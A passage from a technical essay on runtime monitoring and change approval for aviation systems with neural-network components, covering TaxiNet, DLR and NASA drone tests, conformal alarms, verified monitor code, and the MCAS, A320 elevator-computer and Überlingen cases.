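Suppose the cargo aircraft's planner makes one dangerous decision in 10,000 flight hours, and the monitor checks the planner once a second, or 36 million times over those hours. If the monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous decisions and raises a false alarm on only one safe check in a million, it will produce about one genuine alarm and 36 false ones. About 97 per cent of its alarms will be false, even though it will be right on 99.9999 per cent of checks.

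Let p be the probability of danger at any one check, d the probability that the monitor detects it, and f the probability of a false alarm on a safe check. The genuine share of alarms is then

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, even a very small f can make most alarms false. For half the alarms to be genuine, f would have to fall to about one in 36 million. Each alarm makes the cargo aircraft end its flight at the airstrip, so an f of one in a million would cause a needless diversion about every 280 flight hours.

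Designers can reduce false alarms by having the monitor respond only after several alarms in a row. If random noise triggers the monitor on 1 per cent of checks, and each check is independent, three checks in a row will all give false alarms about once in a million times. During the two seconds this adds, the cargo aircraft loses about 8 metres of height, but an aircraft sinking at 50 metres per second would lose 100 metres. Waiting does not help with a dirty lens or a stuck sensor, which gives the same wrong reading every time.

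Some monitors raise more false alarms than others. Small measurement errors rarely trigger a minimum-height monitor, because the aircraft stays far above that height on a normal flight. A monitor that compares images with training data may trigger whenever the scene is unfamiliar, even if the network's output is correct.

### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system, is a well-studied test case for monitoring perception. A camera on the wing photographs the runway ahead, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The network has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, according to *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020). Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres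 of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) reported a demonstration in which engineers added conventional monitors to such a network. As Cofer explains, three of them estimated the distance from the centreline without using the network. The first added up the aircraft's movements from its satellite-measured velocity, the second found the painted line with an ordinary image-processing program, and the third used accelerations measured by inertial sensors. A selector used whichever estimate had the highest confidence.

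Small measurement errors build up when velocity or acceleration is summed over time to estimate position. Over 30 seconds, a constant error of 0.05 metres per second in the satellite velocity produces a position error of 1.5 metres, and a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration produces one of ½ × 0.01 × 30², or 4.5 metres. The image-processing monitor therefore corrected the satellite estimate, and the inertial monitor was used only when the other two were unavailable, starting from the better of their estimates.

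If the aircraft was heading too far from the line, the system slowed or stopped it. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, an aircraft needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second but only about 6 metres from 5 metres per second. Slowing also gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data and helped determine when the aircraft could return to normal speed.

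To produce a realistic failure, the engineers trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They also ran a network trained only on afternoon images at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both demonstrations. Changes in sunlight could mislead the network without affecting the satellite receiver, so these conditions favoured the design. Two demonstrations also give little evidence of how often the monitors would fail.

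The work has since extended from taxiing to collision avoidance. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration with two aircraft in which a runtime assurance (RTA) system compared a neural network's planned route with a conventional planner's. The trials included a deliberately defective network and a moving area of bad weather. *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* (Warwick) reports that Boeing has also demonstrated machine-learned taxiing on a Cessna Caravan in a project with EASA.

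He, Schumann and Yu argue in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* that simple thresholds are usually not enough to monitor a network like this. They wrote rules about how long a problem lasts and tested them on a simulated taxiing aircraft. One rule raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts over ten seconds, which ignores brief errors that the steering would correct anyway. But in ten seconds, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second with a 10-degree error moves nearly 9 metres sideways. At 25 knots it moves 22 metres, almost the distance from the centreline to the edge of a runway 45 metres wide. The permitted delay therefore has to depend on speed.

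### Checking the ODD from a drone

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of ODD monitoring at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The network was meant to detect people on a landing pad, so that an air taxi could abort its landing if anyone was there. The ODD covered a small area of an airfield, at heights of 20 to 50 metres and speeds up to 10 metres per second, with the camera within 10 degrees of vertical.

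In October 2022 the researchers flew a six-rotor drone 12 times, mostly over mannequins, and deliberately left the ODD on some flights. They recorded 6,993 images and labelled 587 of them, chosen at random. Across all flights, 74 per cent of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51 per cent of the mannequins. For images taken within the ODD, those figures rose to 96 and 87 per cent.

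The improvement is large, but the network still missed 13 per cent of the mannequins in conditions meant to suit it. Some of these misses may have been less serious than they sound, because a detection counted only if the network placed its box accurately. The network could also process up to 15 images a second, so a hovering aircraft would have many chances to find someone. However, misses will tend to repeat, because a person whose clothes blend into the concrete looks much the same in every image. The chance of missing the same person in three successive images would therefore be higher than the roughly 1 in 450 expected if misses were independent.

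The researchers also monitored the images themselves. They measured brightness, colour saturation, the spread of grey levels and the number of edges, and compared these with the training images. Their measure of difference, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how the quantities vary together. Suppose that brighter training images usually contain more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average on both quantities has a distance of about 1.6. An equally bright image whose number of edges is 1.5 standard deviations below average has a distance of 4.7. A monitor that checked each quantity separately would treat the two images alike.

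For the last flight, the researchers covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape. The drone flew at a permitted height, speed and camera angle, so a monitor that checked only those would have detected no fault. Brightness, saturation and grey levels were also similar to those on normal flights. Only the edge measure clearly separated the images, never exceeding 0.01 with the tape or falling below 0.1 without it. The result is convincing for blur, but a monitor without the edge measure might have missed the blur, and other faults may need measures that nobody has included.

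Torens and colleagues had not connected their monitor to the autopilot, so their tests show that it can filter out unreliable detections but not that it can prevent an accident. In its guidance, EASA asks for monitoring of a learned function's inputs and outputs, and for evidence that separate protective measures are independent. If designers switch the function off for the rest of the flight once the aircraft leaves the ODD, the function may seldom be available. If they allow it to be switched back on, they need evidence that it is reliable again.

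### NASA's drones and their imaginary crowds

In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues report flights in which several monitors worked together. On 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, an eight-rotor NASA drone carried a system that only recorded what it would have done. On 54 more flights, the last in October 2023, the system sent commands to the autopilot.

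The system compared the drone's position with a map of obstacles twice a second and commanded it to hover if it came within 50 feet (15 metres) of one. If the pilot's radio link failed, the drone was to fly to an assigned landing place. If satellite navigation failed or less than 200 seconds of battery time remained, the drone was to land immediately. When alarms coincided, landing immediately took priority, followed by flying to the assigned landing place and then hovering.

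Once a second, the system also calculated where the drone would hit the ground if it lost control. It then estimated the chance of a casualty from the population density, the shelter available and the energy of the impact. Using a table that combined this chance with the likelihood of losing control, it chose one of three responses: continue, fly to the assigned landing place, or land at once.

On one flight, the drone hovered twice near buildings and then turned towards its assigned landing place as it approached a crowd. Later, over a denser crowd in a narrow gap between two buildings, it began to land immediately because the order to land outranked a simultaneous order to hover. After each response, a pilot took over and flew the drone past the hazard.

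The buildings and crowds existed only in the software, and the researchers raised the calculated risk by entering a strong wind instead of damaging the drone. Ancel and colleagues write that this arrangement "yielded good verification results yet did not achieve full validation". Verification shows that a system follows its rules, and validation shows that the rules are right. In the landing over the crowd, the software followed its table correctly, but descending onto a real crowd could injure the people the rule was supposed to protect.

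The drone also had no independent controller to fly it if the autopilot failed, which Ancel and colleagues say a complete RTA system would need. The flights are good evidence that several monitors can run together and send correctly ranked commands in time, but much weaker evidence that the drone would be safe over a city.

### An alert with a guaranteed miss rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that lets engineers set an alarm's average miss rate in advance. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) applies it to test flights, in which pilots fly aircraft whose behaviour engineers do not yet know precisely. The pilot needs a warning early enough to abandon the manoeuvre before the aircraft exceeds a limit.

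Suppose engineers simulate 19 dangerous flights and score each one, giving lower scores to those that look more dangerous. They set the alarm to sound at any score up to the highest of the 19, so it misses a new dangerous flight only if that flight scores higher than all of them. If the new flight comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the probability of a miss is one in 20, or 5 per cent. In general, with N dangerous examples and a permitted miss rate ε, the alarm threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.

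Feldman and colleagues tested their monitor only in simulation. They varied the properties of a simple aircraft model while a simulated pilot applied rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A flight counted as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. The monitor used the last three sets of readings to predict the aircraft's behaviour a quarter of a second ahead, then compared the prediction with the nearest safe and unsafe examples.

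The researchers calibrated the monitor on 50 unsafe flights, repeated this with ten sets of data, and tested it on 500 flights. On average, its miss rate stayed within the chosen limit. It distinguished safe flights from unsafe ones better than most alternatives, but not better than a simple score based on the predicted sideways acceleration. When engineers can state the physical limit, they may not need the more general method.

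With 50 unsafe examples, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is one in 51, or about 2 per cent. Guaranteeing a rate of one in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 unsafe examples. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, since an alarm that sounded on every flight would never miss a danger. The guaranteed rate is also an average across all dangerous flights. If a fifth of those flights were in gusts and the rest in calm air, a monitor could miss 20 per cent of the dangerous flights in gusts and 1.25 per cent of those in calm air, and still have an overall miss rate of 5 per cent.

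The guarantee holds only if the real flight is like one more random draw from the simulated flights, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. This fails if the aircraft's properties lie outside the simulated range, if the pilot flies another manoeuvre, or if the simulator omits something important. In these cases, the alarm would still display a precise-looking risk figure. A quarter of a second is also barely enough time for an alert person to begin reacting, so a practical system would probably have to predict further ahead or start the recovery automatically.

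### From a written rule to a running program

A programming error can disable a monitor even when its rule is sound. Copilot and RTLola reduce this risk by generating the monitor's program from a short formal rule. NASA uses Copilot on experimental drones. Both tools work with streams, which are sequences of values over time. For the cargo aircraft's height rule, engineers would define streams for height, distance to the airstrip and ground speed, plus a trigger that activates the recovery function.

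In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) illustrate Copilot with a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings, turns the heating on below 18 degrees and turns it off above 21. Copilot translates this rule into a C program that stores the five readings. At each step, the program calculates the average, checks both limits and replaces the oldest reading with the newest. It uses a fixed amount of memory and contains no loops that could run forever. A height monitor could average its readings in the same way to smooth out noise.

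Copilot could still make a mistake in the translation, so Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier, which proves separately for each monitor that the C program matches the rule. The proof resembles mathematical induction. It first shows that the rule and the program start with the same stored values. It then shows that if the values match at any moment, they still match after one more step and the same triggers have fired, whatever the new input. For the thermostat, this takes five small proofs about the starting values and 44 about the step, 30 of which show that the program never reads or writes outside its block of memory.

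The verifier found several errors in Copilot, which Copilot's developers then fixed. In one, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1, although the rule language defines it as 0. In a collision monitor, an error like this might make two aircraft with no closing speed appear to be approaching each other. NASA's Langley Research Center has used the verifier on monitors that were flown on drones and warn of dangerous flight mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite signal.

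The proof does not show that the rule is right or that the sensors are accurate. If the height reading is 300 metres too high, a perfectly translated height rule will let the aircraft descend too far. The proof also does not cover timing. For the Langley drones, engineers relied on randomised tests and measurements to show that the monitors used limited time and memory.

Some of the translation also has to be trusted. The compiler turns C into machine instructions, but the verifier examines the program before the compiler's usual optimisations are applied. If users turn those optimisations on, Scott and colleagues have to trust that they don't change the program's meaning. The verifier normally shows that the rule and the program perform the same decimal calculations in the same order, but not that rounding errors are harmless. It also assumes that the software responding to an alarm does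 not interfere with the monitor's memory.

### Certifying a generated monitor

In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues from DLR, the CISPA research centre and the air-taxi company Volocopter examine how such a monitor might satisfy DO-178C. They use RTLola to check ADS-B, the radio signal by which an aircraft reports its own position. A faulty or forged signal could make another aircraft turn the wrong way, so the industry standard for collision avoidance requires a second sensor to confirm the report by measuring the aircraft's position directly. The two positions must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in range and 200 feet in height, and the system must repeat the check every ten seconds.

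In this scheme, the requirement in ordinary language is the high-level requirement and the RTLola rule is the detailed one. RTLola translates the rule into a Rust program. Each requirement has a number, which is repeated beside the matching rule and code so that a reviewer can trace the requirement through both. People can then review and test the code as they would any other airborne software.

For several of the standard's objectives, including the code's compliance with the rule, Torens and colleagues write that "Automated compilation ensures compliance." That is true only if the translator is reliable, and they leave its formal qualification to future work.

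Two mistakes in the printed example show what could go wrong. One requirement limits the error in the other aircraft's direction to 0.8 degrees at ranges beyond 14 nautical miles, but the rule as printed raises an alarm when the error is within the limit and none when it is too large. The printed Rust code also differs from the rule it is supposed to implement, because it applies a trigonometric function to one number instead of to a whole fraction. At 14 nautical miles, the rule gives an error of about 0.8 degrees, while the code gives about minus 89.

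Both mistakes may have been made in preparing the paper, and they don't show that RTLola translates rules incorrectly. A proof of the kind that CopilotVerifier produces would expose the second mistake, because the code and the rule disagree, but a program that faithfully reproduced the reversed rule in the first would pass. To find the first mistake, someone would have to compare the rule with the original requirement or test it with a signal known to be bad.

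### When the function and the monitor fail together

A correct monitor offers little protection if the same conditions cause errors in both the monitor and the function it checks. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists hidden or obscured centreline markings among the reasons a taxiing aircraft might leave the runway. In the Collins design, worn paint could cause errors in both the network and the image-processing monitor. If that monitor mistook the edge of a tarmac repair for the centreline and reported high confidence, it would also corrupt the satellite estimate that it corrects. The inertial monitor might then start from the same wrong position, and all three monitors would agree on it.

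Shared equipment creates similar problems. In DLR's flight tests, the network and its monitors ran on one small computer, and Torens and colleagues say they left out the independent hardware that certification would require. On NASA's drone, the system that detected hazards needed the ordinary autopilot to carry out its commands.

The people who design a system can be a common cause too. If one team writes a single list of conditions and uses it for the training images and the ODD monitor, anything the team leaves out, such as plastic sheeting, will be missing from both.

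Developers can begin by listing everything that the function and the monitor share, including sensors, power, processors, maps and assumptions. They can separate some of these and make the rest fail on purpose, for example by covering the camera lens, freezing the height reading or feeding the receiver a false satellite position, to check whether the monitor still triggers a safe response. These tests provide good evidence about known causes of joint failure, but they cannot reveal causes that nobody listed.

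To find the others, developers need to compare the errors each part makes in the same situations. Suppose that shadow flights record 2,000 obstructed fields. The network wrongly classifies 100 of them as clear, and an infrared monitor misses 40, or 2 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would fail on about two fields. If both fail on 20, the monitor misses a fifth of the network's errors, ten times its overall miss rate. Recordings of those 20 fields may show why. For example, the fields might all contain wire fences too thin for either camera to pick out.

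Even if the infrared monitor caught all 100 of the network's recorded errors, engineers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 3 per cent of such errors. That would be useful protection for an aircraft that must land in a field because no airstrip is within reach, but it would not justify letting the planner give up a reachable airstrip for a field that the network has classified as clear. The height rule, which has its own assured sensors, should continue to determine that choice until developers have recorded many more of the network's errors.

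## Whether the safety argument survives a changed component

A record of the field-checking network's errors applies to only one version of the network. If the developers retrain it on images of fields under plastic sheeting, the new version may miss different obstacles than the old one did. The infrared monitor stays the same, but engineers no longer know what share of the network's errors it will catch.

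A change can also cause trouble through emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and appears in no part's specification. This can happen without machine learning. Suppose delivery drones fly side by side, 150 metres apart, and each moves 30 metres sideways if anything comes too close. For another drone, too close means within 100 metres. If one drone dodges a bird, it is still 120 metres from its neighbour, which flies straight on. An update then increases the sideways move to 60 metres to leave more room. Now a drone that dodges a bird comes within 90 metres of its neighbour, which moves aside and causes the next one to do the same. One bird can push a whole row of drones off course, even though every drone meets its specification.

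### How authorities approve changes now

European and American rules classify changes to an approved design as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. In Europe, an approved design organisation can accept its own minor changes, while major ones normally go to the authority for approval. This split is weak because engineers have to classify a change before they fully understand its effects. The drone update could easily look minor because it changes a single number.

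After changing a component's code, developers carry out a change-impact analysis. They use the records that DO-178C requires to find the requirements, tests and other programs that depend on the changed code. They also check whether the new version needs more memory or processor time. This works well for connections inside the software, but it can miss connections that nobody recorded, such as links to a pilot's habits or another company's drone.

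Testers also repeat earlier tests on the affected parts to check that the change hasn't broken anything. These regression tests can miss an interaction that nobody had a reason to test before. For example, an old test might place two drones 80 metres apart and check that they separate. The updated drones would pass more easily than the old ones, but the test would miss the chain reaction, which needs at least three drones. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since even 20 components form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

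### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. Their size and position made the controls feel too light at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The original version activated only in steep, high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees.

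After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The stabiliser has less effect at those speeds, so Boeing raised the limit on its movement to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the g-force condition, which meant one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could trigger the system. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing these changes to the FAA. FAA flight-test staff knew about the changes, but key certification engineers did not.

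Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees. In the original design, the stabiliser would have stopped at 0.6 degrees after about two seconds, however slowly the pilot reacted. Raising the limit therefore made safety depend much more on the four-second assumption. A House of Representatives committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012.

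MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it. When Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, it reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the sensor fault behind it, so the pilots did not get the several other warnings that the fault would have set off. In October 2018 and March 2019, two aircraft crashed after MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor, and 346 people died. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft.

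An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined the approval in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function", Reuters reported. The panel also concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to properly assess Boeing's proposed certification work, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

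A simple runtime monitor would probably have prevented both crashes. On the first of those flights, the readings from the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors differed by about 21 degrees. The redesigned MCAS compares the readings and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing had not required such a check because, in its hazard assessment, it classed the failure as major and accepted reliance on one sensor. MCAS was also much like a recovery function, since it moved the tail automatically when a measurement passed a threshold. Engineers who give a protective function more authority have to reassess what happens when it acts by mistake.

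### The A320 elevator computers

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the official narrative republished by NTSB Reports (2025). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds.

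Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines to remove software version L104 from the computers that control the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) explained that solar flares could cause one type of computer running L104 to move the elevators without a command, which in the worst case could overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next passenger flight. The order affected around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated the work at three hours per aircraft.

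FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reported that L104 was itself meant to make flying safer by protecting against loss of control. Software cannot change how often radiation strikes a chip, but it can limit the damage. A particle may flip one binary digit in memory, turning a stored 100 into 4,196 if that digit was worth 4,096. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that the Airbus A380's landing-gear software kept three copies of every critical value, so it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another.

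Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that L104 added a function without enough protection of this kind. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, thought new software might make a computer more vulnerable if it left out protective code from an earlier version. Both were speculating, and investigators have not confirmed either explanation.

*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, states that the nose probably dropped while control was switching between two elevator computers. JetBlue identified the second computer as faulty and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued in July 2026, still describes the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". The directive now lets airlines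 install unaffected versions other than L103+. The American investigators leading the inquiry appear not to have published a final report.

If Airbus is right, the mistake was to assume that the new version would tolerate corrupted memory as well as the old one did. Ordinary regression tests could easily miss the difference, because they check the software's answers with its memory intact.

A monitor like the cargo aircraft's height rule would not have helped, since losing 100 feet is harmless at 35,000 feet. A monitor that compared the elevators' movement with the autopilot's command might have detected the fault. It would have had to act within a fraction of a second, because people without seat belts leave their seats as soon as the cabin accelerates downwards faster than gravity. It would also have needed its own protection against radiation.

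### Überlingen

Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in July 2002. Airlines had fitted TCAS over the preceding years, a larger change than a software update, which neither aircraft had just received. Controllers had been responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and now an onboard system could also tell crews to climb or descend. German investigators concluded that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that aviation had not integrated the system properly.

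Seven seconds before the Russian crew's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, the controller told them to descend. He could not see the TCAS instruction on his screen, and he repeated his own. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instruction. TCAS depended on both crews following its instructions, while the controller expected the Russian crew to follow his. Either arrangement might have worked alone, but the crew could not follow both instructions.

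TCAS is a runtime monitor, and it gave the two crews compatible instructions. Maintenance work had disabled the usual on-screen display of the controllers' own conflict warning. Better monitoring could still have helped. A later version of TCAS is more likely to reverse its instructions when one aircraft does the opposite of what it was told, which here would have meant telling the cargo jet to climb. Showing TCAS instructions on the controller's screen might have stopped him from contradicting them.

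In January 2001, two Japanese airliners narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction and the other followed TCAS. Clear international guidance to follow TCAS when the two conflicted came only after the collision at Überlingen.

### What could go wrong on an autonomous aircraft

A retrained network can make fewer errors overall and still introduce new dangers. Suppose the old field-checking network misjudges 50 of 10,000 test images and the new one misjudges 40. If the old network judged 25 of those 40 images correctly, the update has introduced 25 new errors. Engineers have no evidence yet that the infrared monitor would catch them.

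A new sensor can be more accurate but slower. If a height reading arrives half a second later than before, an aircraft sinking at 50 metres per second loses another 25 metres before its monitor can react. Designers may also want the planner to use the better sensor, but then a single fault could give both the planner and the monitor wrong readings.

Extra weight can make the monitor's calculation wrong even if nobody changes the software. From 1,200 metres, with a ground speed of 40 metres per second, the cargo aircraft needs 375 seconds to reach an airstrip 15 kilometres away. Descending at 2.5 metres per second on one engine, it arrives at a height of 262 metres, just above the 250 metres that the height rule requires. If a heavier load increases the descent rate to 3 metres per second, it arrives at only 75 metres. The monitor would still allow this unless somebody had updated the descent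 rate it uses.

A drone's safety can also depend on other operators' updates. Suppose the old software makes a drone turn right when it meets another head-on, and the new software makes it turn left. Either rule works if every drone follows it, but a drone with the old software and one with the new would turn towards the same side. If drones meet at random and a tenth of them have the update, 18 per cent of meetings will be between an updated drone and one without the update, rising to 50 per cent when half have it.

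Mixed fleets can last for years. U.S. airlines have avoided newer flight-management software for the 737 MAX because of its glitches and still prefer a version nearly ten years old, according to *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026).

Two monitors on the same aircraft can also trigger each other. Suppose a low-speed monitor lowers the nose when the aircraft slows to 45 metres per second, and keeps it down until the speed reaches 48. The aircraft loses about 14 metres of height, ignoring drag. An update raises the target to 50 metres per second for a better safety margin, which increases the loss to 24 metres. If the aircraft starts the manoeuvre 20 metres above its minimum height, the height monitor now raises the nose before the aircraft reaches the target speed. The aircraft slows again and the low-speed monitor takes over, even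 though each monitor might pass all its own tests.

### Changing the planner behind a fixed monitor

Run-time assurance seems to avoid most of this work. Its safety proof holds for any command, so developers could retrain the planner every week without repeating the proof.

The proof depends on how the aircraft moves, what its sensors measure and how the recovery function flies it. A heavier load affects the aircraft's movement, and a new sensor affects the measurements. The recovery function may fly the aircraft differently after an update to the autopilot that carries out its commands. After any of these changes, engineers have to check whether the envelope is still correct.

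A new planner can increase the accident rate even if the monitor is as reliable as before, because the monitor may have to intervene more often. The earlier estimate of one accident in a billion hours was based on a planner that makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours. If a retrained planner saves fuel by flying closer to the limits, and the monitor has to intervene once in 100 hours as a result, the accident rate rises to one in 10 million hours.

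An independent monitor therefore justifies much more freedom to change the planner, within limits. The authority should cap how often the new planner may need the monitor. Developers also have to show that the new planner doesn't take processor time from the monitor or share more causes of failure with it than the old planner did.

### Contracts between components

A component contract records what a component needs from the rest of the aircraft and what it provides. The planner's contract might assume a position update every second, accurate to 20 metres, and guarantee a new route within half a second, using no more than 30 per cent of the processor's time. A new planner can replace the old one if it needs no more and provides no less than the contract states. One that takes 0.8 seconds to produce a route breaks the contract, even if its routes are better.

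Contracts would expose some of the problems described above. The height monitor's contract would assume that the aircraft descends no faster than 2.5 metres per second on one engine, and the heavier load would violate that assumption. If a contract had limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees, Boeing would have had to revise the contract, and every analysis that relied on it, before raising the limit to 2.5 degrees. At Überlingen, comparing the contracts for TCAS and air traffic control could have revealed a contradiction, because the first would have assumed that crews always follow TCAS and the second that they always follow the controller.

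In 2015, John Backes, Darren Cofer and colleagues tested contracts on a realistic design, NASA's model of an airliner with four redundant flight-control computers. They wrote each software component's requirements as a contract of assumptions and guarantees, then used a program called AGREE to prove requirements for the whole system from those of its parts. If developers replace one component, they can check the new one against the same contract and keep the proof that combines the parts.

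The proof covers only what people wrote in the contracts. The four computers were part of a research model. A contract about their signals would not reveal that pilots react more slowly than expected. Contracts would not have prevented the A320 problem either, unless somebody had specified how each part should handle corrupted memory. When several companies are involved, it can be hard to establish who is responsible for that. Hepher (2025), in *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*, reports that Thales, which makes the elevator computer, said software outside its responsibility supported the function in question.

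Bull, Latham and colleagues (2015), in *Consolidated New Approval Method*, extended the idea to the whole aviation system, including crew training, maintenance and air traffic control. They divide the safety argument into modules linked by "assurance contracts" and appoint an argument architect to manage the links. This suits changes like the introduction of TCAS (collision avoidance), whose effects crossed the boundary between aircraft and controllers. The architect would still depend on specialists to notice that a change affects someone else's module.

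### Updating the case with data from service

An assurance case usually describes what engineers believed when the authority approved the aircraft. Developers can keep it current by attaching a measurement to each important assumption and reviewing the claim when the measurement contradicts the assumption. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) applied this idea to an autonomous aircraft taxiing system, deriving safety indicators from the system's safety case and using them to revise the risk assessment. The example shows how to connect the measurements to the argument, but it doesn't show that the method has prevented accidents in an operating fleet.

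For the cargo aircraft, one assumption is that the monitor has to intervene no more than once in 10,000 flight hours. Suppose a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, installs a new planner. In the first 20,000 hours, which take about three and a half weeks, the monitor should intervene about twice at most. If it intervenes seven times, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because a planner that met the limit would cause seven or more interventions in fewer than one in 200 such periods. The operator should then return to the old version, even if every intervention succeeded.

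Measurements like this work well for finding frequent problems, but a rare one may go unnoticed until it injures somebody. Engineers also have to decide what to measure, because a count of interventions would miss a planner that often flies over the town without breaking a height limit.

Operators and authorities already collect much of the information they would need. Airlines analyse recorded flight data and report faults, manufacturers investigate them, and authorities can make a repair compulsory. In its paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA suggested that authorities also ask how companies will detect worsening performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deploying an AI system.

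The speed of this process varies greatly. Airbus and the authorities acted on the A320 problem 29 days after the incident. A glitch in the 737 MAX's newer flight-management software first appeared at the Canadian airline WestJet in November 2024, but an FAA review board did not rule on it until October 2026. The glitch could disconnect automatic flight guidance during an aborted landing, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*.

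Ostrower reported that the FAA decided the glitch was not a safety risk because "pilots retain full control of the aircraft" and receive clear indications. That argument is reasonable for an airliner with two pilots. An aircraft with nobody on board would need another system that could complete the climb, and evidence that this system works.

### Approving an update without starting again

An authority could reasonably accept a shorter assessment of an update if the developers can show which parts of the original safety argument still hold. How much of the assessment they need to repeat depends on what they changed.

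| Change | Evidence that can usually stay | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained planner with the same inputs and outputs | Safety envelope, monitor and recovery function | New errors, frequency of interventions, and causes of failure shared with the monitor |
| New height sensor | Tests of the recovery manoeuvre | Accuracy, delay, sensor faults and safety margins |
| Heavier load | Proof that the monitor's code matches its rule | Descent rate, safety envelope and recovery function |
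| New collision-avoidance software | Evidence about avoiding the ground, if the two systems cannot conflict | Encounters with every version still flying |
| New monitor or recovery function | Tests of the planner alone | Most of the RTA safety argument |

Developers should run the old and new versions of a retrained planner on the same recorded flights and simulated emergencies, and examine every case in which only the new one fails. They should also corrupt the new version's memory and delay its inputs, because tests under normal conditions would miss a problem like the one suspected on the A320. They then need to test it alongside the monitors and with several aircraft at once, because a test of one component would not reveal the drones' chain reaction or the conflict between the two monitors.

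Shadow operations can then show how often the monitor would have to intervene with the new planner. A fleet of 100 aircraft can fly the 30,000 hours needed to support a limit of one in 10,000 in about five weeks, provided the monitor would never have had to intervene during those hours. That is practical for an update every six months, but monthly updates would require a larger fleet or a weaker claim. Shadow flights also can't show how the new planner's choices would affect other aircraft, because the planner isn't controlling the aircraft it flies on.

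The first aircraft to use the update should therefore fly where a mistake would do little harm, such as over farmland with several airstrips within reach. The operator can extend the update to the rest of the fleet if the measurements stay within limits agreed beforehand with the authority. The operator should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall, as Airbus did with L103+. Reinstalling it is safe only if it still suits the aircraft's current weight and sensors and the software on nearby aircraft, so developers have to keep testing the old version after replacing it.
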